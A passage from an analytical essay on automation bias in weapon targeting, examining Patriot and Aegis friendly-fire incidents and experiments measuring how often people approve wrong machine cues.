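| Rules of engagement | The rules were too weak to stop a crew firing in self-defence on a misclassified friendly aircraft | Partly. The rules allowed the crew to fire, so a doubtful crew could have held back |
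| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Partly, by waiting |
| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the crew lacked the wider air picture | Hardly. They could only ask over a radio relay through a nearby battery |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | Not in the time available, though they might have chased the codes earlier |
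| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about | No. A broken transponder and a missile are equally silent |
| Routing and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles would fly | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | No |

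The IFF failure contributed to both the computer's error and the crew's. Patriot's computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. If the crew also took the silence as confirmation of the label, they counted one broken transponder as two pieces of evidence. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, McCarthy (2013) concludes that the battery depended on a single source of identification, the encrypted Mode 4 of IFF, which failed. Without a data link, the battery could not receive identifications from others, such as the crew of a radar aircraft.

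The RAF board thought that the absence of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but the codes might not have saved the Tornado. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it wouldn't have answered a Mode 1 query either. A wider air picture would have been more likely to help because it didn't depend on the transponder. The board thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

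A check after take-off could also have revealed the fault long before a Patriot crew had to interpret the missing reply. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during its mission. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off.

The broad criteria are a less clear case of shared evidence. The board thought they should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. If tighter criteria would have excluded the Tornado, its radar data must have differed from an Iraqi missile's, and the crew had evidence they didn't know how to use. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms, and being more alert would not have given them the knowledge they lacked.

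Waiting might have helped even a poorly informed crew. According to the board, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado on their screen as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't have known that in advance, and if the target had really been a missile, the delay could have killed them.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the time for the same decision at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. The RAF board's figure of one minute is probably the better estimate, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. If the true figure was ten seconds, the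 crew had much less opportunity to wait for the Tornado to turn.

Operators defer to a machine when they set aside evidence against its recommendation, and the board mentions no such evidence in its summary that was on the screen and that the crew could have been expected to recognise. The loss of ZG710 therefore looks mainly like a case in which the crew and the system relied on the same evidence, with training that discouraged the crew from waiting for more.

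It also looks like a case of consent, because the board describes a crew who decided to engage and launched the missile. But the board doesn't name the firing mode in its summary, so this is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, but they don't say which incidents.

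### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The batteries were using this interlock on 2 April 2003, when two US Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot fire destroyed one and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

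There are two accounts of how this happened. The first is Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

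On this account, the agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed to the people involved. The batteries used the same type of system, so a weakness in how it classified tracks could mislead both. The command centre had already heard from the first battery when it designated the track, so it hardly provided independent confirmation. The nuclear industry's dependence formulas model this sort of link between successive human errors. Two radars in different places are still a better check than one radar read twice, since some errors would show up on only one of them, but this error evidently showed up on both.

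In Hawley's 2017 account, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile where there was no missile or aircraft. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit White's aircraft instead.

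The accounts therefore differ on whether anyone gave an explicit order to fire and on what the radars were following. Central Command describes operators who mistook a real jet for a missile, while Hawley describes a phantom. Hawley's own 2007 report describes the jet as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version. But Central Command did not explain in its summary how several crews could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, and interference would explain it.

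Investigators may have recorded the order to make the launchers ready as an order to launch, because it had that effect. This would reconcile the two accounts, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. Central Command's version comes from an official investigation, but it is available here only through a newspaper's report of a summary. Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, but he was writing 14 years after the event. Whether a person ordered White's aircraft to be fired on is best treated as unsettled.

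The two versions describe different failures. If Central Command is right, people consented to an engagement after treating reports as separate evidence when they were not independent. If Hawley is right, nobody consented to fire at that track. Somebody called for readiness, which also removed the only interlock between the false track and a launch. The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

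Accounts of the aftermath are also hard to reconcile. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that a later Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, concluding that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. If the board was right, the tactical director had contrary evidence and failed to use it. That would be closer to deference than anything known about the Tornado case.

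The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in a joint operation, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery could engage only with specific permission from the Air Force, and decisions about ballistic missiles often have to be made too quickly for that. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, but luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

The Army later gave operators a better interlock called Weapon Safe, which blocks automatic engagements and requires explicit consent to each one, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This guards against the accident he describes near Karbala, where an order to get ready led to a shot. It would have done little to protect ZG710, because the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them and apparently meant to fire.

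### An assumption that nobody tested

Hawley and his colleagues spent much of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching Patriot crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because a person can't handle all the steps of such an engagement in time. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the system and kept using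 the mode.

Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the developers and the Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but they never tested that assumption or covered the errors in operator training.

Hawley calls the underlying practice "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people without asking whether people can do it.

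Hawley's second theme is automation bias among the crews, which he calls automation misuse. Their training rewarded fast, routine drills. The Army's personnel system put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and moved them on before they became expert. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its formal mode.

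The evidence for undisciplined automation is stronger than the evidence for bias at the moment of firing. Establishing bias would require showing similar crews the same track without the missile label and seeing whether they still called it a missile, and Hawley had no such comparison. He had plenty of evidence that the crews were trained to trust the machine, but a distrustful crew that saw ZG710's symbol and got no IFF reply might well have fired too.

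Soldiers interviewed later also rated other problems as more harmful than automation bias. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0, the second lowest of the eight.

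Automation bias may still have been common, because the soldiers were judging potential harm rather than frequency, and people may not notice the bias in themselves. The warrant officers who specialise in the system's technical and tactical use seemed more worried about it than others, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The top-ranked problem may also cause the bias, because an operator who doesn't know that a label rests on very broad criteria has no particular reason to question it.

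### Lone batteries and thousands of friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems didn't share information. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", though people tended to assume that ships, radar aircraft and Patriot batteries were passing tracks to one another. Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

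Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The panel put this at 4,000 friends to each enemy. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere.

The same ratio could have helped an operator. Suppose that a friendly aircraft was only a thousandth as likely as a real missile to be labelled a missile and fail to answer IFF. With 4,000 friends to each enemy, four out of five tracks that met both conditions would still be friendly. The thousandth is hypothetical, and the panel's ratio compares flights with ballistic missiles, not anti-radiation missiles. But any classifier that searches for rare targets among many harmless objects can produce mostly false alarms. The operator can learn how many of each are in the air without the radar,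 so a radar fault can't corrupt that information.

The record of US engagements suggests that the ballistic-missile label was more reliable than the anti-radiation-missile label, a difference that an instruction to trust "the system" doesn't account for. Crews engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, of which nine were real, and one as an anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it fits the RAF board's complaint that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

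Trust and speed also had benefits. The panel judged that eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the panel called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Hawley accepts that a large salvo requires a high level of automation, because operators who insist on handling each engagement could be overwhelmed.

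The panel recommended more operator oversight and control, but its own evidence suggests this would help only if operators also got better information. An operator who fully controlled the launch but had only the Tornado battery's single source of identification would still see what appeared to be a missile that didn't answer identification signals.

### Programmed rules and learned classifiers

In 2003, Patriot's computer classified objects from radar measurements using criteria that engineers had programmed, not machine learning. Hawley calls this logic "brittle", meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Learned classifiers can have the same weakness, but their errors arise differently, so some lessons from Patriot apply to them better than others.

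The operator of a machine-learning system is in almost the same position as the Patriot crews. She receives a label that she didn't produce, often with little time and no outside source to check it against. If the label is wrong because of a dead transponder or a blinded camera, it makes no difference to her whether the software learned its rules or an engineer wrote them. The people running a programme can also just as easily assume, without testing it, that a person will catch a neural network's errors.

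Patriot's classification error was probably easier to fix than a learned classifier's would be. An investigator could read the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, see that a descending Tornado met them and recommend a tighter definition. Engineers usually can't tell from a learned classifier's weights which objects it will confuse, so they have to test it on many examples, including ones unlike its training data. They are therefore less able to tell an operator in advance which labels to doubt.

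Operators may also differ in what they can see. A Patriot operator saw a symbol and some measurements, not the aircraft, whereas someone reviewing a classifier's labels on drone video can look at the object. The reviewer therefore has a better chance of catching a gross mistake on her own, but she also has more opportunity to defer to the label, because she has more contrary evidence to ignore. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers follow a wrong label, since the rate can't be estimated from two shootdowns by a radar-based system.

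### How the Navy used a similar system

Kahn and colleagues find that the US Navy's ship-based Aegis system functions very similarly to Patriot. Both can identify tracks automatically or let people do it by hand. Each has one setting that picks out threats for people to engage and another that fires unless a person stops it.

The services used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred human decisions and involved several qualified officers and sailors in identifying a track, even when Aegis could identify it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised crews to assign as many air units as possible to any contact that didn't reply.

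The manual's advice is valuable because another aircraft is a separate source of evidence. Its pilot can identify a Tornado by sight even if the Tornado's transponder isn't working. But the same passage requires the crew to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. Under that rule, a Navy crew with a minute to decide and no aircraft nearby would have reached the same conclusion about ZG710 as the Patriot crew. The Navy crew could have done better only with better information or more time.

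The comparison also does not show how much safer the Navy's approach is, because Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for the two systems and a ship has more people available than a battery's van. They conclude that both approaches leave a risk of disaster.

Hawley's 2007 report describes how the Army later tried a new coordination centre at Patriot battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where the crew gather sensor data and decide when to fire. It was meant to give decision-makers a fuller picture than two soldiers in a van could have. When the Army tested it with new software in 2006, fratricides, and conditions like those that had caused them in 2003, were still far too frequent. However, the test crews had not reached the required standard in training, so the results don't show whether the new arrangement worked.

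### When the ship had the right data

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew instead reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack, and the ship fired.

The crew were under extreme stress. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, USS Stark, the year before. They expected an attack and apparently interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

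Unlike in the Patriot cases, the data here were correct and people introduced the error. A rule that lets a weapon fire only when the machine recommends a target and a person agrees could have stopped the engagement, provided that the correct identification kept the machine from recommending the target. On the Vincennes, the crew could fire on its own identification. Giving people more authority over a weapon can therefore cause wrong engagements as well as prevent them. The calculation for the invented drone leaves out this risk because it assumes that every wrong engagement begins with a wrong cue.

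### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the findings at length. The Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group, were attacking the strike group around the carrier Harry S. Truman with drones and cruise missiles. People on the Gettysburg mistook a jet that was about to land on the carrier for one of the cruise missiles. The jet's two crew members ejected before the ship's missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. About a minute later, the crew of a second jet saw another missile turn towards them. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet.

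Several sources of evidence had failed or were weak. The ship's IFF had broken down intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. The Gettysburg had also restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed, and restored coverage only shortly before firing.

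The IFF failure resembles the one in 2003, when the Tornado's transponder couldn't answer. This time the fault was on the firing side, in the Gettysburg's equipment, which couldn't properly receive, process or display the jets' identities. In both cases the people deciding whether to fire didn't know about the fault, so they couldn't allow for it when they saw a track without a friendly identification.

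Here, however, the investigators found the decision wrong given all the information available to the commanding officer, even though he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team couldn't help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* also reports that they found the decision was not prudent. During the engagement, people called for a ceasefire, and the crew either ignored the calls or didn't hear them. If the crew ignored them, that points to deference or a fixed belief, but if nobody heard them, the person deciding never had them as evidence.

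Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes the error to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. Its crew therefore had less chance to learn the carrier's flying routine, which could have given them information about the track that their faulty equipment did not provide.

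Neither TWZ's account nor the Navy's summary makes clear whether the software or a crew member first identified the jet as a missile, so the Gettysburg case can't be counted as a clear example of a person approving a machine's wrong cue. It is better evidence about the Navy's style of human control, because it shows that a crew with many trained people can still fire on a friendly aircraft if they don't know which of their instruments have failed.

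Navy officials told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. They also said that the software problem with IFF was not limited to cruisers. If a captain doubted his own display and asked another ship to confirm the track, that ship's equipment might have had the same fault.

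## Experiments on how a cue changes human judgement

An operator may approve a wrong cue because she would have made the same mistake without it, or because seeing the cue changed her answer. Accident investigators can rarely tell which, but experimenters can test for each. They measure how often a person would make the classifier's mistakes anyway by having both label the same pictures separately. They measure the cue's effect by showing people labels, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how many people accept the wrong ones.

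### Do people and classifiers fail on the same images?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency for comparing two judges who see the same pictures. It starts from how often the judges match, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a classifier each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so they would match on 68. If they actually match on 84, they are halfway between 68 and the maximum of 100, so their error consistency, written κ (kappa), is 0.5. In general,

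κ = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) ÷ (1 − matches expected by chance),

with the matches written as shares of all the pictures. A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means that both judges fail on exactly the same pictures. A negative κ means that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

κ is useful for safety estimates because it equals the weight a in the nuclear industry's dependence formulas when both judges err equally often. In that case, the chance that the person is wrong on a picture the classifier got wrong is κ + (1 − κ)n, where n is her ordinary error rate. In the example, this chance is 60%, three times her ordinary rate of 20%.

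Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with standard neural networks. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories, such as cars, dogs or chairs. In one set of 1,280 pictures, each object had the surface texture of another, for example a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. κ for these pictures averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system.

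With those values, an operator who errs on 5% of pictures would approve about 11 of every 100 wrong cues from a classifier like ResNet-50. A second network would approve about 73. So a person who has not yet seen the cue can be a fairly independent check on a neural network, and a much better one than a second network.

These figures probably overstate the operator's independence somewhat, because pictures that set shape against texture are good at separating people from networks. On plain black silhouettes, more accurate networks made errors more like people's, though on ordinary photographs they agreed slightly less with people. A thermal image of a vehicle also lacks most surface texture, so it may be closer to a silhouette than to a photograph. On the other hand, κ counts two judges as matching whenever both are wrong, even if one calls a cat an elephant and the other calls it a chair.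 An operator approves a wrong cue only if she makes the same mistake as the classifier, which happens less often.

Networks have improved a great deal since 2020, and some evidence suggests they have become more like people. *Beyond accuracy* tested networks that tend to classify pictures by texture, whereas people use shape. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that image-generating models used to classify pictures chose by shape 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the errors of vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, were closer to people's than those of older networks.

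Models have also become more accurate. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on pictures distorted in six ways that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as turning them into mosaics of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people. If a more accurate classifier also classifies pictures more as people do, a person is less likely to notice the mistakes it still makes.

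The gap between people's errors and models' errors had not closed for the models tested up to 2025. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, on six tests of chart reading, the models' pattern of errors resembled people's much less than the patterns of two halves of the human group resembled each other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the difference between people and machines is "probably real" but that κ is too noisy to rank models. A weapons programme therefore can't assume that its classifier has ResNet-50's κ of 0.068, and it would need many pictures of its own targets to estimate the real figure.

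### Identifying aircraft with advice

The label on the screen can change the operator's answer. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose early work on the subject used simulated flight, described automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how recommendations change people's judgement in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. After answering, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then keep their answer or change it.

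Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This figure includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures how open people were to influence, not how often they approved a wrong answer. Those who had got every practice aircraft right switched in response to AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. People who knew a little about AI switched more than those who knew nothing (25% against 20%), while the most knowledgeable switched least (16%). Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The differences are modest, though, and none of these groups came close to following the machine every time.

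A later study does allow an estimate of the wrong-approval rate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of the cases in which its advice was wrong. The public did so in 18.2%. (Both figures adjust for differences such as age and practice score.)

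Those rates leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, who would also approve the cue. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so perhaps 23% of them already agreed with any given wrong advice. Adding them to those who switched gives a wrong-approval rate of about 31%. Most of that comes from the cadets' own errors, and only about 11% of those who started with the right answer gave it up. For the public, the same calculation gives about 66% wrong approvals and 35% of right answers lost. Both figures may be too high, because the public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, and may have improved with experience.

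The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when the instructions said it was still undergoing testing. The description made little difference to the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if such descriptions are usually true. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Weapon operators will presumably be told that their system has passed its tests, so their situation is more likely to match the condition in which the cadets switched more often.

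### Random advice on whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot, which had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes, disagreed with them at random half of the time.

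In the laboratory version, 135 people from a university sample reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. These figures are consistent with about 53% of the people who had been right switching to the wrong answer. Including those who had already made the same mistake as the robot, participants accepted about two-thirds of its wrong labels. An online version with 423 people produced more reversals (67.3%), and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected by chance.

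It made little difference whether the robot seemed human. Participants reversed their judgement 67.9% of the time for an animated humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. A label on a targeting screen is much more like the text box than the humanoid.

Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it looks with hindsight. Participants in the online version rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and they had no way of learning that its answers were random. They also couldn't look at the symbol again, so their only evidence against the robot was a memory of something they had seen for less than a second. The people who reversed had been less sure of their first answer (about 49 on a scale of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs). The experiment is therefore most relevant to an operator who can't go back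 and check. A drone operator with the object still in view has more reason to keep her own answer.

The two-thirds figure also covers mistakes in both directions. Participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had first said "civilian", so they would have accepted somewhat fewer of the robot's wrong "enemy" labels than of its wrong "civilian" labels. A consent rule is meant to catch the wrong "enemy" labels.

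### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Unlike the participants so far, radiologists are experts in their task. They search an image for something rare and serious while software suggests where it is, much as a targeting operator does.

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

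| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have shown the difference between them. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got 54.5% of the images wrong. They may have approved fewer wrong suggestions than that, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion could have chosen another wrong category. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made unaided.

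A smaller study of brain scans provides that missing comparison, and its result for experts is much more encouraging. Nine readers each searched 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature of the arteries as an aneurysm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers correctly called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

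With only 30 readings in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with a rule that everyone defers to a machine. The difference in tasks may partly explain why the mammography study had a different result. A reader may find it easier to dismiss a marked spot as a normal artery than to reject a suggested category when two neighbouring categories on a scale both seem plausible. If so, an operator might resist a wrong "launcher" label on a clearly visible crane more easily than a wrong estimate of how likely a blurred vehicle is to be hostile.

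### Adding the cue's effect to the errors already shared

The experiments with an unaided baseline can be compared by the share of right answers people lose when they see a wrong cue. These shares are rough calculations from the published figures. For the brain scans, any suspicion of an aneurysm counts as an error.

| Group | Error rate without the cue | Error rate with a wrong cue | Share of right answers lost |
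|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| University participants, drone simulation | 28% | 66% | 53% |
| Inexperienced readers of brain scans | 37% | 77% | 63% |
| Moderately experienced readers | 40% | 53% | 22% |
| Very experienced readers | 37% | 37% | 0% |

The range is so wide that no single figure for "automation bias" could serve in a safety argument.

In the aircraft and drone experiments, wrong cues were assigned at random, so they were no more common on difficult pictures than on easy ones. A real classifier tends to give wrong cues on pictures that people also find somewhat harder, and the effect of the cue adds to that difficulty.

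If a classifier with ResNet-50's κ gives 100 wrong cues, the operator with a 5% error rate would misjudge about 11.5 of those cases without seeing the cue. If the cue then changes 11% of her remaining right answers to wrong ones, as it did for the cadets, she approves about 21 wrong cues in all. If it changes 53%, as in the drone simulation, she approves about 58. A safety argument that assumed independence would predict 5. These totals are only illustrations because the inputs come from unrelated tasks, but in the second case the cue accounts for far more of the wrong approvals than the mistakes that she and the classifier share. Both totals may also be too low, because people follow a cue more readily when they are unsure, as they are with hard pictures.

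### What raises and lowers the rate

**Past reliability.** People follow wrong advice more often when the adviser has a good record. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An earlier brief on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues describes how Tesla's then president tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The brief also cites a study in which drivers who had first used a capable system carried their trust over to other systems, which might be less capable.

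This makes it harder to benefit from a better classifier. Suppose engineers halve its errors, from 100 wrong cues in 10,000 to 50. If the operator used to approve half of the wrong cues and now approves all of them because the system is so rarely wrong, there are 50 wrong engagements either way. That is an extreme case, and improving the classifier will usually still be worthwhile. But an operator whose system is right 99 times in 100 has much more reason to stop checking than the participants in these experiments had. The advice was wrong about half of the time in the aircraft and drone experiments, and in 12 of the last 40 cases in the mammography study.

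**Time and workload.** The evidence that hurry increases deference is weaker than one might expect. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, sometimes covering one of the three identifying features completely. Somebody who can't see the tail has good reason to rely more on an adviser, however much time they have.

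A study at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested a time limit more directly. Gupta (2026) describes it in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper. He reports that users followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time and felt more confident even after it had misled them. He also reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty AI rather than override it. If the odds had started at three to one, tripling them would raise the rate from 75% to 90%. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gupta's account is second-hand and doesn't give the starting odds for that part of the study or describe the tasks. The direction is plausible because it takes time to work out a better answer than the AI's.

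Kahn and colleagues note that time limits, difficulty, workload and stress can either increase or reduce automation bias. Time pressure might reduce it, for example, if a rushed operator falls back on a simple rule such as "don't fire unless sure".

Skill at the task seems to help more than knowledge of AI. In both radiology studies, the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best. In the nine-country survey, people with high practice scores switched less often, while knowledge of AI had a small and uneven effect. In the comparison with West Point, a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Neither did the practice score, although that analysis covered only 870 answers and could have missed a modest effect. A course on how neural networks fail may still be useful, but these results better support training operators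 to recognise vehicles.

**Explanations.** A classifier can be designed to explain its answer so that the operator can spot a bad reason. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin summarise, suggests that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially for people who know little about AI. Designs that prompted people to verify the answer themselves worked better. This makes sense for targeting, where an arrow pointing to the supposed launch tube gives the operator something to check in the picture, while a sentence saying that the object "matches known launchers" only repeats the label in a more convincing form. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that the fluent, assured language of generative models makes people accept more of their errors, but notes that none of the studies it reviewed had tested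 this directly.

**Accountability.** Taking a decision seriously does not seem to be enough to make people check a recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could mean the death of children. Participants reported taking the task seriously, but they still reversed most of the answers the robot disagreed with. Neither this simulation nor the aircraft experiments compared people who would have to justify their answers with people who would not, so they can't show what formal responsibility adds.

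Fear of blame might change an operator's answers without making her better at telling targets from other objects. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point to research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An operator who expects an inquiry might therefore refuse more cues, both right and wrong. That would lower her wrong-approval rate, but she would also miss more valid engagements.

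### When people trust the machine too little

Some people reject algorithmic advice that they should accept, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, cites both algorithm aversion and automation bias as reasons to doubt that a person and an AI tool will reliably catch each other's errors. In targeting, algorithm aversion leads operators to veto more valid engagements.

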